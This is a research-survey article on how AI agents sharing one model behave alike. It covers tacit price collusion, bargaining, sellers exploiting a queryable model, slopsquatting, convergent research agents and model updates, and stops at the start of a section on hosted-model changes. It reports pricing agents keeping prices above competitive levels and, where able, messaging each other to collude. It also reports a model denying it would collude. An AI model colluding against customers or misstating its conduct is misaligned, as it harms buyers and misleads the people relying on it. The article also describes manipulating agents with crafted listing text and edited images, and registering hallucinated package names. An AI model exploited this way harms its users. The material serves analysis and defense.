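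Concern about price wars helped raise the agents' prices. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, its price rose by an average of 0.039. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The agents also tended to follow each other's price changes, which can punish a rival for undercutting.

However, the consultancy Keystone used the same demand model and found that agents running on OpenAI's o3-mini reached the competitive price.

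### Separating shared weights from learned coordination

Agents that respond to one another's past prices can coordinate even if they run on different models. The effect of shared weights is easiest to see in the first period, when there are no past prices to respond to. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four providers, run with little or no reasoning. Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude sellers at exactly 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model, although the temperature setting allowed random variation.

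Matching prices didn't always raise the sellers' profits. The competitive price in this market was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers stayed at 3.00, where each earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing.

In most other markets, prices fell during the first 30 periods and then settled. A Gemini seller that had just been undercut lowered its price 51% of the time early on, but only 22% of the time later. High prices therefore lasted partly because sellers reacted less often to being undercut, and not only because the threat of punishment deterred price cuts.

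The next table shows how much of the possible gain from collusion the sellers captured. Competitive profits count as 0% and monopoly profits as 100%.

| Sellers in the market | Share of the possible gain | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
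| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers' low profits don't reflect competition. Their prices drifted so high that many customers bought nothing.

Mixing models does not reliably reduce collusion. On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets, and only the market with one of each model was clearly more competitive. Other models seemed to charge higher prices when paired with Gemini, although the evidence for any one pairing is weak because Lee compared so many. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, the DeepSeek sellers charged about six cents less than the Gemini sellers and captured 87% of the possible gain, compared with 59% for the Gemini sellers.

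Giving pricing agents different goals or information may do more to lower prices than giving them different models. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two agents on the same model priced 22% above the competitive level when both were told to value long-run profit. The figure fell to 10% when one had a short-term goal, and to 7% when one saw less data on its rival's past prices. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one only lowered it to 21%. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, but only 3% above it with five.

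Shared errors can also raise prices when sellers set a price for each customer. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) shows that customers do worse as the sellers' algorithms make more correlated errors. Suppose two sellers each mistake 10% of bargain hunters for people who will pay a high price. If the errors are independent, only 1% of bargain hunters get a high price from both sellers, compared with 10% if both sellers use the same algorithm and data.

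### Hundreds of agents in social dilemmas

When sellers keep prices high, they cooperate at their customers' expense. In a social dilemma, cooperation helps the whole group, but each member does better by leaving it to others. Suppose each player can keep one dollar or put it into a common fund, which doubles the money and divides it equally among all players. Each player ends up with $2 if everyone contributes and $1 if nobody does. But a player who contributes a dollar gets back only 50 cents in a group of four, and about 3 cents in a group of 64.

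*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this game and two others. In one, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. In the other, players harvest a shared resource that can run out. The researchers asked a model to describe a strategy in words, then had the same model turn it into a short program. The program played all 20 rounds without calling the model again, which made groups of up to 256 practical. Each program received the number of others that had cooperated, but not their identities.

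For each game, the researchers collected 512 cooperative and 512 selfish strategies from each of three small models. Groups of selfish Gemini programs still did well in the common-fund game, partly because they were more willing to cooperate in the first round. Groups of selfish GPT programs did almost as badly as possible. But Gemini did worst in large groups with the shared resource, where even 64 cooperative programs together achieved only half the possible welfare.

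The researchers then simulated 512 users who could copy one another's choice of model and attitude. Users were more likely to copy someone whose agent had earned more, so the herding was among the users rather than their agents. In the table, 0% is the worst possible welfare for the group and 100% is the best.

| | Common fund | Half must contribute | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Groups of 4:** users with selfish agents | 60% | 82% | 44% |
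| **Groups of 4:** welfare | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| **Groups of 64:** users with selfish agents | 89% | 91% | 81% |
| **Groups of 64:** welfare | 4% | 23% | 15% |

When users copy successful users, most can end up with the same kind of agent. In simulated groups of 64, 80% of users ended up with selfish GPT agents in the game where half must contribute, and 65% in the common-fund game. Small groups did better, probably because some happened to consist entirely of cooperative agents, whose high earnings encouraged others to copy them. Real users may switch less readily, since the simulation left out brand loyalty and the cost of changing products.

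### Buyers and sellers on the same model

Suppose a buyer will pay up to $100 for a used bicycle and the seller will accept as little as $60. Any price in between leaves both better off, but they disagree about the price, which determines how they split the $40 gain.

Agents on similar models may agree more easily. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) reports that models generally reached more deals with opponents from the same series, with GPT-4o mini as the exception. The paper suggests that similar training produces compatible negotiating styles. For example, two copies that both treat $80 as a fair price could settle quickly, while a seller that holds out for $90 might not reach a deal with a buyer that stops at $75. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports the same pattern in nearly the same words, so the two papers may not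 be independent evidence.

Negotiating agents don't need to share a model to reach a deal. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), OpenAI's o3 reached a deal in 98% of its negotiations as a buyer and 95.6% as a seller, averaged over five opponents.

Using the same model on both sides doesn't guarantee an equal split either, because a model can be better at one role than the other. In the same tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 72.6% of the gains as a seller, which would mean a price of about $89 for the bicycle. But its tougher bargaining also meant it closed the fewest deals as a seller, at 91.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded the most as a buyer, keeping only 24.3% of the gains.

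The seller's model may also matter more than the buyer's, as *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found in simulated consumer markets. If a shared model consistently gave sellers 60% of the gains, people who bought and sold equally often would come out even, but someone who only bought would pay slightly more every time, such as $84 for the bicycle instead of $80.

Persuasive language only partly explains differences in negotiation outcomes. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), replacing free conversation with structured messages didn't detectably change the buyer's share for five models, including GPT-5.2. But sellers running on some other models did better when they could talk freely.

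A shared model gives both sides the same general ability. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents traded employees' real belongings in four parallel markets. Two ran entirely on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, participants were randomly assigned either Opus or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*. Opus sellers earned $2.68 more per item and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. These differences are sizable because the average deal was worth only a little over $21. People with the weaker model didn't clearly notice their disadvantage. Even with equal models, one side could gain an edge by studying the other's model beforehand.

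### Identical prices are not an agreement

US antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices, but charging the same price is not in itself an agreement. Two gas stations that watch each other's signs may match every price change without making a deal. A court can order companies to stop making agreements, but it can't sensibly order a gas station to ignore a competitor's prices.

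Shared software makes the distinction harder to draw. In August 2025, a federal appeals court in *Gibson v. Cendyn* rejected a claim that Las Vegas hotels had broken antitrust law by separately licensing the same pricing software. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp thinks the decision was wrong. In *Algorithmic Price Fixing*, he notes that hotels didn't have to accept the recommended prices but usually did, and that an "autopilot" feature could enter them automatically.

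The argument that pricing software is illegal is stronger when the software passes information between competitors. The Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, over this kind of sharing. Keppo and colleagues say their results support the theory behind the lawsuit, because prices fell when one agent had less data about its rival.

California has changed its antitrust law to cover anyone who distributes a common pricing algorithm and coerces others into adopting its recommended prices. Hovenkamp believes the hotel case would have come out differently under this law. But it would be hard to accuse a company of coercion if it only sells access to a general-purpose model and leaves its customers free to ignore the answers.

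The two headphone shops would therefore be hard to prosecute if each had chosen the model on its own and shared no private data. If they had agreed to use it to keep prices high, that agreement could be illegal. Messages between their agents could also be evidence. Fish and colleagues report that in an experiment by Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated businesses, models that could communicate did so to collude.

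A shop owner can't rule out collusion by asking the model. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no, although the same family of models had kept prices high in their experiment. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But it may be difficult to find out which seller is responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini raised market prices, while the sellers that priced just below it made more money.

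## Exploiting a model that anyone can query

A seller can often buy access to the same model that its customers' agents run on. It can test offers on its own copy to see which ones the copy accepts, then use what it learns on real customers. This lets the seller learn the agents' habits before its first sale, whereas the people who learned to take the empty road had to discover them while playing.

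### Paying once to learn about every agent

To exploit a shared model, an attacker, who may be an ordinary seller breaking no law, first estimates its policy by giving it many situations and recording how often it chooses each action. The attacker then works out the best response to that policy and uses it against every agent on the model. The attacker does the learning offline, so those agents have no chance to notice it or adapt.

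If learning the policy costs C, and the attacker then gains g from each of N agents,

Net gain = N × g − C

If every agent had an unrelated policy, the attacker would have to pay C for each one, and the net gain would be N × (g − C). Suppose learning a policy costs $1,000 and exploiting it brings in $17.50 per agent. The attacker would make $174,000 from 10,000 agents on one model, but would lose $982.50 per agent if their policies were unrelated.

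### A seller facing identical limits

Suppose a product costs $60 to make and the seller offers it to everyone at one price. Each buyer's agent will pay up to a limit, which is what the product is worth to its user. The limits average $100.

If they are spread evenly from $80 to $120, a price p in that range attracts a share (120 − p)/40 of the buyers, so

Seller's profit per buyer = (p − 60) × (120 − p)/40

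The seller's best price is $90, halfway between $60 and $120. At that price 75% of the agents buy, so the seller earns an average of $30 × 0.75 = $22.50 per agent. The agents that buy pay an average of $15 less than their limits, which is $11.25 per agent when averaged over all agents.

If every agent has a limit of $100 and the seller knows it, the seller charges $100. Everyone buys, the seller earns $40 per buyer, and the buyers keep none of the surplus.

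Identical limits wouldn't help a seller that didn't know the limit. If it knew only that the agents shared a limit between $80 and $120, with every value equally likely, its best price would still be $90. At that price, it would have a 75% chance of selling to every agent and a 25% chance of selling to none, for an expected profit of $22.50 per agent. Testing the model first would raise that by $17.50, to $40.

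The seller can charge the full $100 only if it has no close competitor. A rival with the same costs could offer $95 and take all the sales.

### Listings rewritten for the model

A seller can also rewrite its product description without changing its price. Allouah and colleagues tested this in ACES, their mock shop. For each type of product, they randomly chose one that agents sometimes bought and had GPT-4.1 rewrite its description to appeal to the agent. They showed GPT-4.1 the page, the product's features and each competitor's share of purchases, and told it not to invent features. They ran the same 200 shopping trips with the old description and with the new one.

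A single rewrite of a product's listing raised its share of purchases by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Most rewrites made no clear difference, but the gain was large in six of the 24 combinations of product type and model. With Gemini, one phone cover's share rose by 23.6 points. If 10,000 agents on that model were buying phone covers, the rewrite would add about 2,360 sales. Some of the gain might disappear if competitors rewrote their listings too, which the experiment didn't test.

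In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much money a single sentence in a product's description is worth. They showed a model two matched products, added a sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. With GPT-4o, a claim to be a best-seller with over 10,000 customers offset a 12.9% higher price, or about $17 on a pair of $130 headphones. Raising the claim to 100,000 customers offset a 21.4% higher price, and a recommendation from audio experts offset 19.8%.

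A notice that only a few were left made up for a price difference of just 1.6%, even though GPT-4o chose the product with the notice 95% of the time when prices were equal. A seller that tested sentences only at equal prices would greatly overestimate the notice's effect.

Some of these sentences are informative, since a product with 100,000 buyers may well be better. But wording mattered even when the facts were the same. GPT-4o would accept a 22.3% higher price when told that nine in ten buyers keep a product than when told that one in ten return it.

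The researchers also tested finding an effective sentence first and using it later. They scored nine sentences on five pairs of headphones, kept the best sentence and measured it again. It supported a price premium 13.3 percentage points larger than the average of the nine. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may respond to different sentences.

### Pictures edited for the model

Many agents process pictures as well as text. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) tested how edited pictures affect models' choices of products, houses, hotels and job candidates. For each task, an image-editing model changed the lighting, background or styling of 100 pictures while keeping the same object, place or person.

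Editing a picture with one general instruction to make it more appealing raised the chance that a model would choose it by about 20 to 40 percentage points. Further rounds of editing, guided by feedback from Gemini 3 Flash, often added another 10 to 30 points. These are averages over nine models, of which only Gemini 3 Flash guided the edits.

An attacker could reuse much of this work on new pictures. The researchers summarized the successful edits as written instructions and applied them in a single step. This worked almost as well as the full procedure for houses and hotels, and slightly better for job candidates. For products, it worked worse than the simple edits, perhaps because different products need different edits.

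In tests with 154 participants, people also preferred the edited pictures, choosing the final versions 62% to 68% of the time and the originals about 30% of the time. Part of the effect is therefore ordinary good photography. Some edits also added plants or better furniture to a hotel room, which a guest could reasonably prefer.

### Package names that models invent

Programmers build software from packages, ready-made pieces of code downloaded by name from a public registry. Anyone can register an unused name for free. Coding models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, so an attacker can register one of those names and upload harmful code under it. Users who then follow the recommendation will install that code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

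In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) collected 576,000 pieces of code from 16 models. Of the 2.23 million packages the models recommended, 19.7% didn't exist. The nonexistent packages had 205,474 different names.

An attacker can predict which invented names to register because models often repeat them. When the researchers ran 500 of the prompts ten more times each, 43% of the invented names came back every time, while 39% never did. An attacker can therefore find a name on one copy of a model and expect other users' copies to recommend it.

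A field test suggests that people install such packages. According to Willison in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Bar Lanyado registered a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing and recorded 30,000 downloads in three months.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the measurement on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names these models mentioned were invented, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. A study of this size, with nearly 200,000 requests, costs around $1,160.

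So far, few people seem to have exploited this. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names that the models invented. At least one of these packages contained malware, but Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of them, and defenders also register names to keep attackers from using them. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

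### An early case from the game of Go

Before language-model agents were common, research on the board game Go showed that an opponent can exploit a fixed policy. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The opponent didn't play Go well, but it won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into serious blunders. The same method beat other Go programs, and human experts could learn to use it.

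KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that a program trained this way no longer lost to the original opponent. But when they trained the opponent further, using 8% as much computing as the defense, it won 92% of its games.

The researchers then trained a program through nine rounds of attack and defense. A new opponent, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program, still beat it in 81% of games. Using a different type of neural network from KataGo's didn't remove the weakness either.

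The defenses made attacks harder but did not stop them. The new attack still won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 version, even when that version searched very far ahead before each move and would easily beat any human player.

### Which defenses reduce the gain

A defense can lower the attacker's gain from each agent or make the policy harder to learn. Making the policy harder to learn may protect a small group of agents, but if enough of them share a model, the attack will still be worth the effort.

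The table applies several defenses to the seller with costs of $60. Without any defense, all the agents have a limit of $100.

| Defense | Seller's best price | Seller earns per buyer | What the seller has to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $40 | One limit |
| Half the users set their own limits | $100 | $30 | The model's limit and the spread of users' limits |
| Agents draw random limits from $80 to $100 | $80 | $20 | The range of the draw |
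| Five models, and the seller can't tell them apart | $90 or $100 | $24 | Five limits |
| Five models, and the seller can tell them apart | Each model's limit | $40 | Five limits |
| The provider detects some probing | $100 | $40 | One limit, at a higher cost |
| The provider updates the model often | The current limit | $40 on average | A new limit after each update |

Private instructions lower the gain from testing the model because the tests don't reveal what users have told their agents. Such instructions can change which product an agent picks, and *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that they can also change which Amazon seller it picks.

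However, private instructions don't fully protect the people who give them. In the table, half the users set their own limits, spread evenly from $80 to $120, but the seller still does best by charging everyone $100. The users with their own limits keep $5 on average, less than half the $11.25 they would keep if everyone set their own limits. The price starts to fall only once more than two-thirds of users do so.

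Random limits help even if the seller knows exactly how agents draw them. Suppose the product is worth $100 to every user, and each agent draws a limit at random between $80 and $100. The seller charges $80, because charging more would lose it more in sales than it gained in price. Every agent buys, and each user gains $20. A fixed limit of $80 would work as well against this seller, but a seller with costs of $85 couldn't sell to any agent without losing money. With random limits, that seller could charge $92.50 and sell to 37.5% of the agents.

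This protection depends on how the agents negotiate. If the seller could start at $100 and slowly lower its price, each agent would buy at its own limit, and the seller would earn $30 per buyer. Drawing a new limit for every offer would be even worse, because the seller could keep offering a price just under $100 until the agent accepted. The draw should also come from outside the model, as should the delay before a retry.

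Spracklen and colleagues found that models invented more package names at higher temperatures, which make their output more random. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), always taking the most probable next word cut the rate of invented names for Python from 24.7% to 19.3%, and letting models look up relevant packages cut it to 11.5%. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a tool that monitors package names while the model is writing.

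*Package Hallucinations* (2025) points out that checking whether a package exists stops working once an attacker has registered the name. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) therefore added a second check that looks for suspicious features in the name and the registry's records. Half of the packages their system flagged were already registered, as poor imitations of well-known projects. A company can go further and let its agents install only packages it has approved. An attacker then gains nothing by registering an invented name unless the harmful package passes the company's review.

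Using several models lowers the seller's gain only if the seller can't tell which model it is facing. In the table, the five models' limits are $80, $90, $100, $110 and $120, with equal numbers of agents on each. A seller that can't tell them apart must choose one price and earns at most $24 per buyer. If it can identify each agent's model, it charges each agent that model's limit and again earns an average of $40 per buyer, though it has to learn five limits instead of one. Rules that require shopping agents to identify themselves could therefore weaken this defense if the identification included the model.

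Different models also share many weaknesses. The claim about 100,000 customers was worth at least 8% on every model that Buecheler and colleagues compared. But the recommendation from experts, which was worth 19.8% with GPT-4o, was worth only 1.6% with Claude Sonnet, partly because Claude reacted so strongly to price. Buecheler and colleagues warn against assuming that results for one model apply to another.

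The same is true of invented package names. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the names were each invented by only one model, which suggests that mixing models would help. But Churilov found 104 names that all five newer models invented, and his counts imply that these made up 42% of all mentions of invented packages. An attacker could concentrate on these shared names. Models from the same family offer even less variety. When Raj and Sahu used a backup model from the same family, it repeated about 84% of the first model's failures.

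Registries can protect users of every model by refusing to register risky names. When Churilov sent an earlier list of shared names to the Python registry, its security team replied that existing rules left only 41 of them open to registration.

Attackers are hard to detect while they study a model because their requests can look normal. Churilov used ordinary programming questions, about half of them from the forum Stack Overflow. One of the five models was also open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it where its developer can't see the requests. Detection can make learning harder, but it doesn't change what an attacker gains from a policy it has already learned.

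A shopping service can also try to detect the manipulation itself. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defenses against harmful instructions hidden in text that agents read. Because an attacker can keep rewording the text until a detector misses it, the defenses that held up best restricted where an agent could get the information it acts on. For example, an agent might accept a delivery address only from its user.

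To counter edited pictures, Cherep and colleagues had a model even out the lighting, background and styling before the agents chose. Doing this three times reduced the edited pictures' advantage but didn't eliminate it, and it made the agents' choices depend more on the order in which they saw the pictures.

Frequent updates can make an attacker's knowledge outdated. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, the model's preference in ACES switched from the bottom row of the page to the top. Listings that sellers had tuned to the preview could then do worse. But a seller can test each new version as soon as it is available. If a round of testing costs $1,000 and brings in $17.50 per buying agent, the seller recovers the cost after 58 agents.

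## Research agents that pursue the same ideas

Identical agents are convenient for attackers but a problem for a laboratory that runs many research agents at once. If the agents all try the same idea, the laboratory pays for all of them but may learn little more than it would from one, while other ideas go untried.

### How many different ideas 100 agents try

Suppose n agents each pick one idea to work on, and each agent picks a given idea with probability p. One agent misses that idea with probability 1 − p, and all n agents miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. At least one of them therefore tries it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Adding this up over all the ideas gives

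Expected number of distinct ideas = sum over ideas of [1 − (1 − p)^n]

If 100 agents each pick one of 100 equally likely ideas independently, the expected number of different ideas tried is 100 × (1 − 0.99^100), or about 63. About 37 ideas therefore go untried on average, even though the agents have no favorites.

Now suppose the agents run on a model that picks one of five favorite ideas 90% of the time. Each favorite has an 18% chance of being picked by a given agent, so the agents almost certainly try all five. The other 95 ideas share the remaining 10%, so each has only about a 10% chance of being tried by at least one agent. On average, the agents try about 9.5 of these, for a total of about 14.5 ideas. The laboratory would need around 900 of these agents to cover 63 ideas.

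These agents duplicate work because they favor the same ideas, even though the effective number of independent agents is still 100. If each agent took an idea that no other agent had claimed, they would cover all 100 ideas.

### Repetition in ideas from language models

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a language model generated 4,000 short research ideas. An idea counted as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier one was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Only 200 ideas, or 5%, were not duplicates. New ideas became rarer as the model generated more, so a longer run would have produced mostly repeats.

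In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found similar repetition in answers to everyday requests, such as for a motto or a metaphor. They had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

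Some of this similarity comes from the request itself, since any two metaphors about time will have something in common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the earlier paper used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline. They attribute much of the measured similarity to the shared request but don't settle whether models are unusually repetitive.

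*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports that language models produce a substantially narrower range of research ideas than human researchers given a comparable task.

### Research teams that settle on one approach

Laboratories now use agents to carry out research as well as propose it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop." In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive. Over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can translate its own code. These agents could communicate, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

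In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the open research problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. When all nine agents started without assigned directions, they soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers.

Agents on newer models also converge. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four Claude Opus 5.5 agents trained a small language model that had not yet learned to follow instructions well. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same public collection of worked reasoning examples as their main source of training data. It made up 76% to 87% of the public data in each agent's first mixture. Of the 447 datasets available, the agents looked at 43 and used 27.

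At hour 36, one agent noticed that all the team's trained models depended on that collection, so it trained another on different data. The new model scored around 55, compared with around 62 for the team's best, and the agent dropped it. A second alternative also scored lower. The comparisons were unfair because the team had spent a day and a half improving models built on the original collection but gave each alternative only one round of experiments.

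The team still succeeded, and after 104 hours its model scored 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the version the model's developer released. But progress slowed sharply. On the scores the agents saw as they worked, the team reached about 60 after spending $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the early choice of data contributed to the slowdown, because every later model was built on it.

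The published literature can also lead agents to the same approach. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to train bad behavior out of small models. Of the methods for reducing sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs), 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Of the methods for reducing power seeking, 95% trained it on comparisons between better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this similarity to the dominant published methods, which the agents read about before they began. A different model might make the same choices after reading the same papers.

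Copies of a model don't always converge on one idea. In *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026), eight copies of an agent worked separately on the same programming problem. Their solutions fell into five groups, which the researchers call idea basins. Each copy mostly stayed in its group, and the final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100. The copies that settled on weak ideas kept refining them even after others had found better ones.

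### What reduces the duplication

In another test, *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared agents working alone with teams of the same number of agents that kept shared records of what they had tried. The table gives the measured effects of several remedies. Each row uses a different measure, so the effect sizes can't be compared directly.

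| Remedy | What was measured | Without | With | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Cases with similarity above 0.8 | 79% | 61% | Jiang and colleagues |
| A vague direction for each agent | Research score, from 0 to 1 | Under 0.69 | 0.97 | Wen and colleagues |
| A detailed idea for each agent | Equally common methods late in the run | About 1.3 | About 1.3 | Chen and colleagues |
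| Shared records | Success rate in puzzle games | 2.2% | 8.0% | Park and colleagues |
| Shared forum | Share of possible improvement achieved | 17.1% | 23.3% | Chen and colleagues |
| Fresh starts from existing work | Average score on 13 tasks, from 0 to 1 | 0.54 | 0.78 | Cai and colleagues |

**Higher temperature.** In the example with five favorites, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would replace each idea's probability with its square root and rescale the results to add up to one. The 100 agents would then try about 49 distinct ideas instead of 14.5. But a real model applies the temperature to each piece of text it generates, not to whole ideas, and high temperatures tend to make the text incoherent. To limit this, Jiang and colleagues excluded the least likely words when they raised the temperature to 2, and most answers were still very similar to one another.

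Changing the instructions may work better. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably made answers more diverse. In *Nova* (2024), a method that alternated planning with searching for new information produced 3.4 times as many unique novel ideas.

**Different starting directions.** Wen and colleagues gave each agent on one team a vague direction, such as using tools to examine a model's internals or changing how much weight each training example gets. The team kept exploring different approaches and reached a score of 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team without directions scored almost three times the 0.23 that two human researchers had reached in seven days. The comparison covered only two teams. Asking Claude to write a large pool of specific ideas in advance worked much worse, partly because the ideas were heavily concentrated in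 a few directions.

Chen and colleagues ran a larger test, with seven teams in each condition. Some teams got five detailed ideas from human researchers, one for each agent. Others got a single idea to share, and the rest got none. At first, the teams with five ideas used the equivalent of 3.7 equally common kinds of method, compared with 2.8 for teams sharing one idea. This difference disappeared within about 20 methods. Teams without human ideas had the highest average final score.

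The agents had to try their assigned idea first but could then drop it for anything that worked better, and a leaderboard showed them what was working. Different starting points may have little lasting effect if all the agents then follow the same scores. However, Wen and colleagues' agents also shared their findings, and the two studies used different models and problems, so it is unclear why their results differed.

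Park and colleagues' agents each claimed a numbered slot and declared an approach different from those already taken. They logged failures as well as successes in a shared record. An agent was supposed to adopt another's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and then to keep at least one variation of its own.

On 25 unfamiliar puzzle games, a team of five agents had the same success rate as 33 agents working alone. None of the 64 agents that tried one of the games alone solved it, but teams of five solved it 65% of the time. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model that had room to improve. The benefit of working in teams came from a few games, and the experiment doesn't show how much of it was due to avoiding duplicate work and how much to sharing discoveries.

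Teams of five also produced nearly twice as much text as five separate agents, and the separate agents did better when the budget was small. On a set of programming tasks without a reliable measure of partial progress, pairs that communicated did no better than pairs that didn't.

Anthropic compared having agents share records with dividing up the work in advance. A team of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 software vulnerabilities, while separate agents assigned to particular sections of code found 21 using about a quarter as much text. Only 12 vulnerabilities were found by both groups. About half the team's findings were outside the sections assigned to the separate agents, and within those sections the two methods were about equally efficient. Assigning areas prevents duplication but also keeps agents from searching wherever they expect to find the most.

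A shared record can also make duplication worse if agents use it to copy the current leader. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, removing the forum appeared to lower the score, but the comparison used only one run per condition, and repeated runs of the same condition differed by more than the drop.

Cai and colleagues periodically made four copies of an agent as it worked. Each copy kept the files but lost the conversation history, which contained the earlier reasoning. After a trial period, only the highest-scoring copy continued. With the same total budget, this method did better than running four agents separately and keeping the best result. Clearing the history and making copies each helped alone, but helped more together.

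Mixing models might reduce duplicated ideas in research teams, but this is largely untested. If the 100 agents in the earlier example were split between two models, each with five favorites and none in common, they would try about 19 distinct ideas, compared with 14.5 for one model. Five such models would raise this to about 32. The gain would probably be smaller with real models because their answers are so similar. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes one idea-generating system that did best with a partly mixed team of eight agents, but reports that adding agents doesn't always help.

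A laboratory can also reject familiar ideas before agents test them. In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, a separate model blocked proposals it rated as too predictable. The resulting methods matched or beat the usual ones on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. But in a separate safety audit, the new method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

### When repeating an idea is worthwhile

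Suppose a laboratory has ten agents and needs one success. One idea has a 30% chance of success, and every other idea has a 1% chance. Whether all ten agents should try the best idea depends on why attempts fail.

| | All ten try the best idea | Each tries a different idea |
|---|---|---|
| **Each attempt succeeds or fails separately** | 97% | 36% |
| **An idea works for every agent or for none** | 30% | 36% |

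Ten attempts at the best idea are far better than one if success depends on details such as finding the right training settings, but nine of them are wasted if the idea is wrong in principle. Real projects have both risks, so a laboratory might start with several agents on the best idea and move them to other ideas if they all fail for the same reason.

Agreement among agents can also reflect good judgment. Across the ten problems that Chen and colleagues studied, teams that explored more widely did not get better results. On two problems, the agents also switched to another kind of training when it started to score higher.

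Repetition also helps a laboratory tell a real improvement from a lucky result. The team in Zhou and colleagues' study evaluated 23 of its models more than once, and 19 of them scored higher the first time than their average in later evaluations. But copies of one model can't be relied on to catch one another's mistakes. All four agents rarely checked whether the answers in their training data were correct. One noticed that some answers looked "like noise" and planned a filter to remove them, but never ran it.

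## Model updates that change every agent at once

In the cases so far, the agents' shared policy stayed the same while they used it. But providers often change their models, and then every agent on a hosted model (one that runs on the provider's computers) changes on the date the provider chooses.

People change their habits too, but at different times. Suppose 10,000 people order the same coffee every week, and all of them stop within a year. If each stops at a random time, the roaster loses about 190 customers a week and has months to react. If 10,000 agents order the coffee and an update makes their model choose a different one, the roaster can lose every order in the first week.

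An update can also create correlation between agents where there was none in earlier records. When a model books the Harbour hotel with probability 90% every night, its agents' choices are uncorrelated across nights. If an update lowers this to 10%, and half the recorded nights come after it, the correlation over the whole period is 0.64. Even with a million agents, the share booking the Harbour then varies from night to night as much as it would with about 1.6 independent agents.

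### How hosted models change

In a silent update, the provider changes the model that runs under a name without telling users beforehand. In an announced replacement, the provider replaces the old version with a new one and retires the old one. In a forced withdrawal, an outside authority makes the provider remove a model.

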